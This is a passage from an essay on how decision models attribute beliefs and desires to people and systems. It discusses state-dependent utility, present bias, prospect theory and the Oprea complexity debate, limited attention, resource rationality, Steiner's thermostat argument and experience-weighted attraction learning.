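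An observer can work out Mina's probabilities by offering her a choice between two bets. One pays a prize if there are biscuits in the cupboard, and the other pays the same prize if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100. If she has no preference between the bets when 60 of the balls are red, her probability for biscuits is 60%. Once the observer knows her probabilities, further bets can be used to work out her utilities. If she is indifferent between an apple and a 70% chance of a biscuit, and getting nothing counts as 0, then the apple is worth 70% as much to her as the biscuit.

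Choices between such bets separate belief from desire only if the prize is worth the same to the person however things turn out. Suppose Mina doesn't mind whether she gets a voucher for free soup tomorrow that is valid only if it rains or one that is valid only if it stays dry. An observer who assumes she enjoys soup equally in any weather will conclude that she thinks rain is 50% likely, but she would make the same choices if she thought rain was only 25% likely and enjoyed soup three times as much when it rained.

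| Mina's probability of rain | Utility of soup in rain | Utility of soup in dry weather | Expected utility of rain voucher | Expected utility of dry voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 20 | 6⅔ | 5 | 5 |

The same trick works for every outcome. Only the product of probability and utility affects the choice, and for any number k,

P(s) × U(s, o) = [k P(s)] × [U(s, o) / k]

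where U(s, o) is the utility of outcome o in state s. The modeller can pick a different k for each state, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. In the example, k is ½ for rain and 1½ for dry weather. If the modeller rescales all of Mina's utilities in this way, both descriptions imply exactly the same preferences between acts, so her choices satisfy Savage's conditions on either. His conditions keep the order of outcomes the same in every state, but they cannot establish that the strength of her desires is the same too. The probabilities are unique only if the modeller assumes that utility does not depend on the state.

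New evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose Mina hears a forecast that is twice as common before rain as before dry weather. If her probability of rain was 50%, it rises to 67%, and if it was 25%, it rises to 40%. In both cases, the rain voucher is now worth exactly twice as much to her as the dry one.

A behaviourist can accept this, since the two descriptions predict the same choices and neither needs to be the true one. But a friend who knows that the chance of rain is 25% would want to know whether Mina has made a mistake. She has under one description, while under the other she has only said yes to soup in bad weather. To find out, the friend needs evidence beyond her choices, such as what she says about the weather or which forecasts she has seen. AI researchers face a related ambiguity when they try to infer from a person's behaviour both their goals and how they pursue them.

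### Four working tests

Together, these authors' arguments suggest four working tests of whether a model attributes beliefs and desires to someone, though none of the authors offers a checklist for modellers.

1. The model has separate parts for belief and desire. Otherwise it could not distinguish Tony from Vince. A model that records only that going to the cupboard is worth 8 to Mina fails, because the 8 mixes her taste for biscuits with her confidence that there are some. (Game theorists need a more formal version of this test for beliefs about other players.)

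2. Evidence changes the beliefs and leaves basic desires alone. When Mina learns that the packet is empty, a biscuit should still be worth 10 to her. Her desire to open the cupboard will disappear, but she only had it because she thought it would get her a biscuit. A model that can predict her new choice only by lowering the utility of biscuits has treated news as a change of taste.

3. The same desires explain choices across situations. Thoma's liking for coffee helps to explain what she does at home, in cafés and on trains. If a modeller has to choose new utilities each morning to match what she drank, the utilities describe her choices without explaining them. A practical check is to estimate the utilities in one setting and keep them fixed when predicting choices in another.

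4. The action makes sense given both. It need not be the best possible action, and the logit rule passes because better options are more likely. But suppose that a modeller sets the precision to −1. Mina now takes the option with the higher "utility" only 27% of the time. The model still has separate numbers for probability and utility, and it may predict well, but someone who reliably avoids what she supposedly wants is better described as wanting something else.

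These tests apply to a description, so a behaviourist can use them too. But both accounts of Mina and the soup can pass all four, which is a reason to treat the tests as a minimum and to look for evidence beyond choices.

### How literally to take the model

A model could pass all four tests even if nothing in Mina's brain resembled its parts. In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith (2005) gives a reason why people manage so well without knowing whether the brain has such parts. He suggests that folk psychology is more like a scientific model, an imaginary structure that people compare with the real thing. Evolutionary biologists do something similar when they work out what would happen in a simplified population in which natural selection acts on a single gene. Philosophers often treat folk psychology instead as a theory, a set of general claims about how minds work.

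Godfrey-Smith points out that scientists can use the same model and disagree about how it resembles its target. One may use it only to turn inputs into predictions, while another takes it to describe the target's inner workings accurately. A third may think that it gets the basic architecture right but the details wrong. He calls these different construals of the model. Mina's colleagues can likewise talk for a long time about what she hopes, fears and plans before it matters whether her brain contains a separate item for each hope.

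Seen this way, much of the quarrel between behaviourists and mentalists is about how to interpret a model that both sides use. An interpretation may still suit some purposes better than others. The caterer can treat utilities as a device for predicting orders. But someone who wants to know whether the dinner guest would take the large apple when alone has to assume that the model also resembles the guest at least in what the guest cares about.

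### Agent or device?

These tests assume that someone has already decided to describe the system in terms of beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) develops a statistical way to make that decision from behaviour alone, by comparing descriptions of the system as a device and as an agent. A device follows a rule that links what it has just encountered to what it does next, while an agent has a goal and acts, with occasional errors, to achieve it. A stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls in a curve. A program that plays Go may also just turn inputs into moves, but its rule is a huge list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

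The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. With 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, there are more than 100 trillion possible rules. Modelled as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons and makes the best move towards it, except when it errs.

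For each kind of description, Orseau and colleagues calculated how probable the observed path was, averaging over all the rules in one case and over all the goals and rates of error in the other. Averaging prevents the device description from winning just because some rule among trillions happens to fit. They gave the two kinds equal odds at the start, so that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, yields

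P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Each score is the negative logarithm of a probability, so lower is better, and each extra point means the path is about 2.7 times less probable. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description scored 11.31 and the device description 18.16, so the path was over 900 times more probable if the triangle had a goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored better, with 18.01 against 37.48 for the agent description.

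The answer depends on which goals and rules the observer includes. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall was classified as a device, but the four goals did not include "avoid walls". The experiment also tested for desires much more than for beliefs, since the agent description assumed that the triangle knew its way around the grid. The method uses only what the system actually did. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) instead adopts a definition from later work by Kenton and colleagues, under which an agent would behave differently if it knew that its actions had different effects.

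In one of the paths, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, much worse than the device description's 64.49. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal, with a penalty for each change to keep the description from assigning a new goal at every step. This added detail improved the score to 30.30, and the triangle counted as an agent again.

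## Which psychological details can a belief-desire model absorb?

Like the triangle, people change their goals, but they also differ from a simple goal-seeker in many other ways. They put off unpleasant tasks, pay too much for long shots and overlook things in plain sight. To add such habits to a model and still find beliefs and desires in it, a modeler has to decide which part of the model each habit belongs to.

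### Revising downward

Dennett's recipe starts from perfect rationality and revises downward. A perfectly rational person believes everything that follows from her beliefs and has no contradictory beliefs. Dennett thought observers could usually ignore most of this, because they only need the person to be rational enough to draw the conclusions that matter to what she is doing. But he set aside irrationality and limited powers of reasoning as "particularly knotty problems".

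Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objected that nobody had explained how to do the revising. He imagined a chess player who knows the rules and can see the board, so a winning series of moves follows from what he already believes. A perfectly rational player would find it, but this one is short of time, can think only a few moves ahead, and loses. Assuming perfect rationality would also imply that any student who wanted to give true answers would score close to 100% in a first logic exam, and that anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem. Dennett held that an observer need not look for beliefs and desires behind plain slips, such as a newspaper seller giving the wrong change. The chess player's mistake is harder to dismiss this way, because he can give a reason for missing the win.

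Jago considered several ways to revise the ideal. An observer could give each person a level of logical competence and remove any belief that requires more. But a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow much longer arguments about it than about anything else, so no single level fits her. An observer could also keep only the consequences that the person is aware of. Jago argued that a principle for working out what a person is aware of could be used to define her beliefs directly, without starting from the ideal. A third option is to remove the beliefs furthest from experience, but the mathematician is again a counterexample, and an observer often can't tell how somebody reached a belief. Jago preferred to start with a small set of beliefs and add whatever the person could derive from them with limited reasoning.

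### One parameter at a time

Economists who study choice have a more practical method. Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, recommended what he called portable extensions of existing models. The modeller adds a psychological assumption to the standard model as a new parameter, and one value of that parameter reproduces the standard model. The extension is portable if it makes predictions wherever the standard model does, so other researchers can test it on choices very different from the ones that suggested it. In lectures at the Russell Sage Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics (2016), Rabin described the routine as reading the evidence, picking an unused Greek letter and building the model. Moving "downward" then means moving the parameter away from the value that reproduces the standard model, by an amount the modeller estimates from data.

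Rabin also wanted economists to test new models on cases the classical model already gets right. He made fun of theories that explain 8,000% of what is wrong with the classical model. Such a theory corrects one failure but, if applied generally, would get 79 other cases wrong that the classical model handles well.

He, Zhao and Bhatia catalogued 89 models of simple choices that involve risk or delay, and reported that researchers have reached no consensus on the right one. But many of the psychological details a modeller might add can be classified by whether they change a person's beliefs, desires or choice rule. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) describe a person who ranks possible consequences and chooses among options that lead to them with certain probabilities. Her beliefs are at fault if she overlooks an option or misjudges its consequences,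 her desires if she pursues the wrong objective, and her choice rule if she fails to pick the option that is best by her own standards. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a fault in desires, since it is unclear what evidence would show that a person who understood everything should have wanted something else.

A psychological detail added to the wrong part of a model can fit the data and still misdescribe the person. One of Rabin's examples is an investor who trades shares constantly and retires $200,000 poorer as a result. A modeller could fit the trades with a utility function that falls as retirement savings rise, but it is much more plausible that the investor wants the money and has mistaken beliefs about the stock market. The two models also make different predictions, because correcting those beliefs would stop the trading only if the investor wanted the money.

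### Present bias

In the standard economic model of choices over time, people discount the future at a constant rate. Present bias adds one parameter, β, which applies to everything later than now:

U = u₀ + β (δ u₁ + δ² u₂ + δ³ u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets now, u₁ is what she gets one period later, and δ is her ordinary patience. When β = 1, this is the standard model. Rabin proposed β = 0.7 as a better general-purpose value.

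Suppose Mina can have a reward worth 100 to her now or one worth 120 next week, with β at 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ at 1. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 120 = 84, so she takes the 100. If she is choosing in advance between the same rewards in weeks 10 and 11, both lie in the future, so they are worth 70 and 84, and she plans to wait. When week 10 arrives, the smaller reward is immediate and worth 100 again, so she changes her mind. In the standard model, the passage of time alone would never change her choice.

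The formula doesn't specify what β represents. It could be a desire, if Mina cares more about the present than about any later week. In that case, her utilities for the two rewards stay the same, but she wants different things today and in week 10. It could be a fault in her choice rule, if she wants the larger reward but the nearness of the smaller one distracts her. It could also be a belief. Someone who thinks that any promise of a later reward has a 30% chance of falling through will also multiply everything later by 0.7, and will make the same choices. As with the soup vouchers, a difference in probability can produce the same choices as a difference in utility. Here, though, new evidence can help distinguish the two, because proof that the person making the offer is reliable should change Mina's choice only if β is a belief.

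Economists often add another parameter that is clearly a belief, the β that a person expects to have in the future. Rabin suggested 0.9 for this, against a true value of 0.7. Mina then predicts that in week 10 she will compare 100 with 0.9 × 120 = 108 and wait. In fact she will compare 100 with 84 and give in. Since she doesn't foresee this, she sees no reason to commit herself to waiting. If she predicted her choice correctly, she would see today that she was going to end up with something worth 70 to her now instead of 84, and would give up as much as 14 now to commit herself. So two people with the same present bias can behave very differently because they have different beliefs about themselves.

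Part of what looks like present bias may be difficulty with arithmetic. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave 500 people 18 sets of choices between earlier and later sums of money, and 18 matching sets with no delay. For instance, instead of valuing $50 paid in 12 months, people valued $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times and is paid immediately. The right answer is $30.64, and anyone who acts on a different one loses money. People undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, just as they did with real delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the present-bias formula to these answers, they got a β of 0.85, although the payments involved no delay. People's answers in the two kinds of task were correlated at 0.34.

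A β inferred from the general shape of people's valuations may therefore partly measure how hard the sums are. Enke and colleagues found that researchers can avoid this problem by delaying both payments by the same amount, as in Mina's choice between weeks 10 and 11, and checking whether people become more patient. A reversal like hers is much better evidence that the present has a special attraction.

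### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979. In their version of 1992, a lottery that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has the value w(p) × v(x), where

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ (−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If α, λ and γ are all 1, this is the average payoff. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates were 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ and, for gains, 0.61 for γ. An α below 1 means each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, and a λ above 1 means losses count for more than gains of the same size. The function w turns each probability into a weight. With a γ of 0.61, a 10% chance gets a weight of 18.6%, and a 90% chance gets 71.2%.

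The table applies these numbers to lotteries over $25. It uses the same γ for losses as for gains.

| Lottery | Average payoff | Sure amount with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.70 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$16.99 |

So the same person pays too much for a long shot, sells a near-certain win too cheaply, buys overpriced insurance against an unlikely loss, and gambles to escape a loss that is almost certain. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. The extra weight on losses, λ, doesn't affect the pattern, since it cancels out when both the lottery and the sure amount are losses. It matters when a lottery mixes gains and losses. This person would accept a coin toss that might lose her $10 only if she could win about $25.

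The function v describes desires about gains and losses rather than about how much money a person ends up with. The weights are harder to classify. Someone can know that the chance of winning is 10% and still give it a weight of 18.6%. The weights for 10% and 90% add up to only 89.8%, so they can't be her degrees of confidence in winning and not winning. They aren't ordinary desires either, since they depend on the probability and not on the prize. They could be a distortion in the choice rule, or they could express an attitude to risk itself, which is a sort of desire about whole gambles.

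The model stays intentional on either reading, provided p remains in it as a separate quantity. When Mina hears that somebody has restocked the cupboard, her probability of finding biscuits rises, and the weight rises with it. A modeller who stored only the weight would have no probability to update. Including the weights can also improve an observer's guesses about beliefs. Suppose Mina is 90% sure there are biscuits, and values at $17 a ticket that pays $25 if she is right. An observer who assumed she multiplies the prize by its probability would conclude that she is only 68% sure.

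### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the fourfold pattern has anything to do with risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes with money in them. Each set was either a lottery, which paid the contents of one box that a computer picked at random, or what Oprea called a deterministic mirror, which paid the average of all 100 boxes. If 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, the lottery is a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever a person thinks of risk. Oprea measured each valuation by giving participants a list of choices between the set and rising sure amounts, and noting the row at which they switched.

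In the main run, with 184 people, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was 80% as strong, even though nobody who chose in the usual loss-averse way could have lost money on the mirrors. About 82% of people showed the patterns without risk, and only 14% showed them in the lotteries alone. People who deviated more in one kind of task tended to deviate more in the other (correlation 0.62). In a further treatment, changing how people stated their valuations had roughly four times as much effect as removing the risk.

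Oprea concluded that these patterns come largely from mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and reveal little about their preferences. He used "preference" to mean a ranking that reflects what is good for the person, and "mistake" to mean a choice that departs from it. On this account, most of w belongs in the choice rule.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and attributed the results to confusion. Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its exact average payoff, while median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as a higher value for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.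 Careless answers alone can create the fourfold pattern. If the sure amounts run from $0 to $25 and someone switches at a random row, her valuations will average $12.50, which is far too high for the 10% chance and far too low for the 90% chance. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) summarises a revised version of the critique, in which the four researchers also attribute the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations to such answers.

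In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along. He also showed that the result depends on using the median. Even among participants with no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors departed from the right answer in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with lotteries remained about as strong. These findings are compatible with his critics' because most people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly, and those who got them wrong mostly erred in the same direction.

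Bernheim and colleagues ran new experiments with over 4,000 people in all. They offered a choice between a safer and a riskier option, and then a version of the same choice without the risk. If people leaned neither way, they would choose the safe option half the time.

| Condition | Safe option chosen, real risk | "Safe" option chosen, no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants answered questions about the options after choosing | 76% | 64% |
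| Participants answered those questions before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| A red box reminded participants when there was no risk | 77% | 56% |

Once the experimenters made it clear that the riskless options carried no risk, people's apparent caution about them mostly vanished, while their caution about real risks hardly changed. Among those who answered the questions beforehand, people who still mistook a riskless task for a risky one chose "safe" 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that participants had mainly been applying their usual attitude to risk to tasks they wrongly thought were risky. The experiments concern caution over small stakes and a related pattern, so they don't directly test whether people overvalue long shots, but they weaken the inference from mistakes in riskless tasks to mistakes in risky ones.

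Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted Oprea's basic finding but rejected the conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky had never called the patterns rational, and they had derived them from general principles of perception, such as people's sensitivity to changes, that also apply without risk. Wakker therefore saw the patterns in riskless tasks as support for prospect theory, and he thought complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do. He traced much of the disagreement to the word "preference", which most economists use for whatever people choose, whether or not the choice is wise.

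The formula for w fits equally well whether a γ of 0.61 reflects a taste or a mistake. The difference doesn't matter to a modeller who only wants to predict which lotteries people will buy, and prospect theory carried over to new groups of people quite reliably in the tests by Andrews and colleagues. But someone who wants to know what a buyer hopes to get out of a gamble needs to know which it is, and can't find out from the quality of the fit.

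### Limited attention

People often choose without noticing everything on offer. Suppose the office kitchen has biscuits, apples and crisps on Monday, and Mina takes a biscuit. On Tuesday the apples are gone, and she takes the crisps. This violates Samuelson's consistency rule, because she chose biscuits over crisps on one day and crisps over biscuits on the next.

The economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay showed in 2012 how to recover some of a person's preferences from choices like these. In their model, a person who faces a set of options S notices only some of them, Γ(S), and picks the best of those:

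c(S) = the best option in Γ(S)

If she notices every option, Γ(S) is the same as S and the model reduces to the standard one. Without some limit on Γ, a modeller could explain any choice by supposing that she noticed only the option she took. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay therefore added the condition that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices.

If Mina hadn't noticed the apples on Monday, their absence on Tuesday wouldn't have changed anything she noticed, and she would have taken a biscuit again. She didn't take one, so she must have noticed the apples. Since she saw them on Monday and took a biscuit, she prefers biscuits to apples.

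Her choices don't settle whether she prefers biscuits or crisps. Perhaps she likes biscuits better but noticed them on Monday only because the apples next to them drew her eye to that shelf, and on Tuesday she saw only the crisps. Or perhaps she likes crisps best but missed them on Monday because the counter was crowded. An observer who knew where she had looked could tell these explanations apart. The condition also makes the model testable. If other choices showed by the same reasoning that she prefers apples to biscuits, no pattern of attention that meets the condition could explain all her choices.

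Bernheim and colleagues would class an overlooked option as a failure to understand the choice, which makes it a matter of belief. It is an odd kind of belief, because Mina may know that the kitchen stocks crisps, and would say so if asked, yet not think of them at the counter. Limited attention is one of the easier details to absorb because it leaves her desires unchanged.

The attention model can still mislead a modeller about what someone wants. Sen's dinner guest, who switched from the medium apple to the small one when the large one was missing, made choices with the same structure as Mina's. By the reasoning above, removing the large apple changed the choice, so the guest noticed the large apple and prefers the medium one. But the guest may well have wanted the large apple most and declined it out of politeness. In that case, the model fits both choices perfectly but misidentifies which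 apple the guest would most enjoy. To avoid this error, the modeller needs a reason to think that attention was the problem, such as a crowded counter or a record of where the person looked.

### The cost of thinking

Jago's chess player lost because he couldn't look far enough ahead. Some psychologists and economists explain such failures as a sensible use of limited time and effort, an approach known as resource rationality. The person chooses a way of thinking, h, that maximises

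expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of h

This model reduces to the standard one if thinking takes no time or effort. Otherwise, a person may do best to stop thinking early and accept some mistakes.

This gives a new reading of the logit rule. Suppose that, without any thought, Mina would pick the cupboard or the apple at random, and that thinking lets her pick the better one with a higher probability, P. One measure of the cost, which comes from information theory, depends on how far her chances are from an even split:

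cost = κ [P ln(2P) + (1 − P) ln(2(1 − P))]

The parameter κ sets how demanding thinking is for her. In the earlier example, the cupboard was worth 8 and the apple 7. The results below use κ = 1.

| Chance of picking the better option | Average utility | Cost of thinking | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 0.00 | 7.50 |
| 73% | 7.73 | 0.11 | 7.62 |
| 90% | 7.90 | 0.37 | 7.53 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 0.69 | 7.31 |

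Mina does best at 73%, which is what the logit rule predicts for a precision of 1. In general, she does best by following the logit rule with a precision of 1/κ. The modeller can now explain what looked like random error as the result of a trade-off, and has a reason to expect more errors when thinking is harder, for example when Mina is tired or in a hurry.

The new parameter changes the choice rule but not her beliefs about the cupboard or her liking for biscuits. In one respect it makes the model more intentional, because her carelessness now has a motive, which is to save effort. It also complicates the idea of a mistake because, as Bernheim and colleagues point out, a shortcut that is worth taking once the effort counts is not a mistake. But a helper who knew what she wanted and could think with less effort might still choose better on her behalf.

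Rabin doubts that the cost of thinking explains much about people's errors. In his Russell Sage Summer Institute lectures, he distinguished errors people make because the right answer is hard from those they make because a wrong answer is tempting. For example, it is easy to see that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but people put extra effort into studying the last few tosses and get the answer wrong. Many investors would earn more if they thought less and put their money in an index fund, which follows the whole market. Someone who has postponed a diet many times has to invent an elaborate story about why tomorrow will be different. Rabin also complained that, for many of the failures economists attribute to complexity, he could think of equally complex tasks that people get right.

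His examples are awkward for any theory in which thinking always improves a choice, including the version in the table. A defender could reply that looking for patterns is a good habit overall but misleads people about coins. But a modeller who can set a new cost for every puzzle can explain anything, just as one with unlimited freedom over attention can. The costs need independent evidence, such as response times or results from the kind of riskless comparison task that Enke and colleagues used.

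### The "as-if" charge

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, accused behavioural economists of claiming greater realism while defending models that are almost surely wrong about how people think. Economists had long defended the standard model by saying that people behave as if they were maximising utility, whatever they actually think. Behavioural economists rejected it as unrealistic but then, according to Berg and Gigerenzer, added terms and parameters to it that "require even more heroic assumptions" about how people decide.

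The formulas support this, if they are meant as accounts of how people think. Under expected utility, someone who buys a lottery ticket has to multiply a probability by a utility. Under prospect theory, she must also raise the probability to the power of 0.61, do the same to its complement, add the two, raise the sum to the power of 1.64, and divide the first result by the last. Resource rationality is more demanding still. Finding the best snack was supposed to be too hard for Mina, but she now has to find the best amount of thought to give that choice, which is harder.

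Rabin (2013), in *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics*, defended the optimising framework against similar doubts from the economists Ronald Harstad and Reinhard Selten. He argued that economists can build limits on rationality into optimising models while trying to keep the models' breadth and the precision of their predictions. He called the resulting improvements imperfect and incremental. In his lectures he added that every model is false, and that a β of 0.7 should be judged by whether it does better than a β of 1.

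Rabin's reply works for prediction. It also works for much of what these models imply about beliefs and desires, because a person can want a biscuit more than an apple, and be fairly sure where the biscuits are, without multiplying one quantity by the other. Rabin insists that utility and beliefs exist apart from choices, and he can hold this while admitting that nobody performs the calculation. The charge that nobody performs it has more force against a parameter that corresponds to no belief, no desire and no known step in anyone's thinking. The γ of prospect theory is close to being such a parameter, which is why economists could agree on the formula for decades and then disagree about whether it describes a taste, a habit of perception or a mistake.

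In *Advancing Beyond Advances in Behavioral Economics*, Fudenberg (2006) urged the field to pay more attention to the foundations of its models and to seek explanations that cover more kinds of behaviour. People's difficulty with valuing complicated things was a promising candidate because it seemed to account for odd choices about both delay and risk. Since the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, this difficulty looks less likely to explain people's caution about risk, so a modeller who wants to describe that caution may have to treat at least some of it as something people want.

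## When do beliefs and desires drop out of a model?

In "Humans aren't agents", Charlie Steiner argued that desires drop out of a model as it covers more circumstances. His example is a thermostat with one temperature sensor, one dial and one switch, which keeps the furnace on while the sensor reads colder than the dial. In an ordinary house, people can predict the thermostat well by supposing that it wants the house at 20°C.

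If somebody blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the bedrooms get cold and the thermostat does nothing about the vents, so it behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. That description fits whether the vents are open or blocked, but it fails if someone holds a candle under the sensor, because the furnace will stay off while the downstairs gets cold. Perhaps the thermostat wants its own sensor to be warm. In the last description in Steiner's series, the thermostat wants to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is lower than the dial's. At that point the word "wants" adds nothing to a description of the circuit, and a modeller may as well use physics.

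In *True Believers*, Dennett playfully granted a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is off, and then took them back. The same mechanism, attached to different parts, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it concerns heat in particular. He then imagined a better thermostat with an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people. The more such links a device has to the temperature of the room, the fewer other jobs its mechanism could do. If someone blocked the vents, a thermostat that could also notice this and call for a repair would still seem to want the whole house warm.

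Desire drops out of the model of the simple thermostat because the thermostat has only one way of responding. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turned this into a requirement called the unity condition. Talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagined a sea animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A rule linking one stimulus to one movement covers everything it does, so "it wants food" adds nothing. Another animal may chase, dig or lie in wait, after different sights and smells. These episodes share only the fact that each movement is likely to bring food, so an observer needs the idea of getting food to see the pattern, and can then predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow. Mina meets the condition if she would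 look in the cupboard, ask a colleague or walk to the shop, depending on where she thought the biscuits were.

### Fruit, Doritos and heroin

Steiner thought people resemble the thermostat. In the environment where humans evolved, a person would behave as if they wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. Offered Doritos, the same person eats those instead, so a model that covers both settings needs something more concrete, such as a desire for things that taste good. If someone then pumps heroin into this person's brain, the person will act as if they want more heroin. Steiner thought a modeller could predict this by using anatomy and chemistry instead of tastes.

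Moving from fruit to Doritos only requires describing the desire better. "Wants fruit" named the food that used to satisfy the desire, while "wants things that taste good" describes the desire itself. This desire still combines with beliefs, since a person who thinks the packet is empty will not open it. The new description also explains choices in two settings rather than one, so it passes one of the four working tests for attributing a desire. *Reducing Agents*, an essay similar to Steiner's, makes a related point with an example about evolution. People who wanted above all to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving, so people do not have that goal, though they may have others.

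Heroin is a more complicated case. A person who has become addicted may borrow money, cross a city or lie to a doctor, and the only thing these actions share is that each is a way to get heroin. Under Bennett's condition, this is a strong reason to attribute a desire for heroin. A belief-desire model cannot predict that an injection would create this desire, because such models take basic desires as given, but chemistry can explain it. A modeller can combine the two by making the strength of the desire depend on the person's past doses, much as hunger changed the weights on taste and health in March and Gluth's experiment. Beliefs and desires stop contributing to the explanation only when an overdose slows the person's breathing.

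So covering more circumstances does not always make a model less intentional. Steiner's conclusion that no single level of idealisation contains a person's true values is easier to defend. If an injection can give someone a new desire, no fixed list of desires will describe that person in every possible environment. Steiner accepted that people want things in the everyday sense, but argued against the idea that the physical facts about a person pick out one privileged set of wants.

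*Reducing Agents* quotes another writer's example of a temptation that is harder to describe as a desire. Someone on a diet feels an urge to eat a cookie on the table. They would feel no urge to press a red button that moved a cookie from a shop into their stomach, and they would gladly press a green button that removed the urge to eat the cookie on the table. If somebody took the cookie away and the dieter forgot about it, they would feel no regret when they remembered it later.

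Someone who still wants to describe the dieter as having a desire can answer each point. The red button supplies a cookie without the taste, and the dieter may want the taste. The green button serves another desire, to lose weight. The lack of regret is harder to explain, but hunger also leaves little regret once it has passed. Each answer adds a qualification, though. If the modeller ends up with a desire to taste a cookie that is in sight, within reach and already unwrapped, and the desire lasts only as long as the cookie stays there, the model describes a trigger, as it did for the sea animal.

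The same essay describes a robot that plays Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into an upright grid and try to get four in a row. Its program explicitly assigns utilities and looks for the best move, and the robot has won 37 games in a row. But if the opponent briefly blocks the top of the grid, the robot lets go of its disc and carries on as if it had made its move. *Reducing Agents* concludes that the robot never had the goal of winning. This is hasty, because an observer could say that the robot wants to win and falsely believes that its disc went in. That becomes a poor description only if the robot keeps making the same mistake no matter how often it is blocked, since evidence is supposed to change beliefs. The essay also concludes that any agent model simpler than the robot's code will fail in some context, which is plausible but applies to every simplified model.

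### Learning without beliefs

In some of the models economists use to describe people who play the same game many times, a few parameters can be adjusted to remove beliefs gradually. A reinforcement learner repeats actions that have worked well and doesn't need to predict what the other player will do. A belief learner predicts the other player's next action from their past ones, and favours the response that should work best if the prediction is right.

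Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, put both into one rule. Each action j has an attraction, V, which changes after every round t:

V_j(t) = [φ N(t−1) V_j(t−1) + w_j π_j(t)] / N(t), where N(t) = ρ N(t−1) + 1

Here π_j is the payoff action j earned in that round, or would have earned given what the other player did. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player took and δ for any other. N measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade. The player then chooses by the logit rule, with attractions in place of utilities. The model reduces to reinforcement learning when δ and ρ are 0, and to belief learning when δ is 1 and ρ equals φ.

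Suppose the other player can go left or right. Action A pays 2 against left and 4 against right, while B pays 5 against left and 1 against right. Both attractions start at 3, N starts at 1, and φ is 1. The player chooses A and the other player goes left, so the player earns 2 but would have earned 5 from B.

| Learner | Attraction of A | Attraction of B | Chance of choosing B next (precision of 1) |
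|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Reinforcement (δ = 0, ρ = 0) | 5 | 3 | 12% |
| In between (δ = 0.5, ρ = 1) | 2.5 | 2.75 | 56% |
| Belief learning (δ = 1, ρ = 1) | 2.5 | 4 | 82% |

The reinforcement learner adds 2 to A and leaves B unchanged. The belief learner averages the old and new figures, which lowers A to (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 and raises B to (3 + 5) / 2 = 4.

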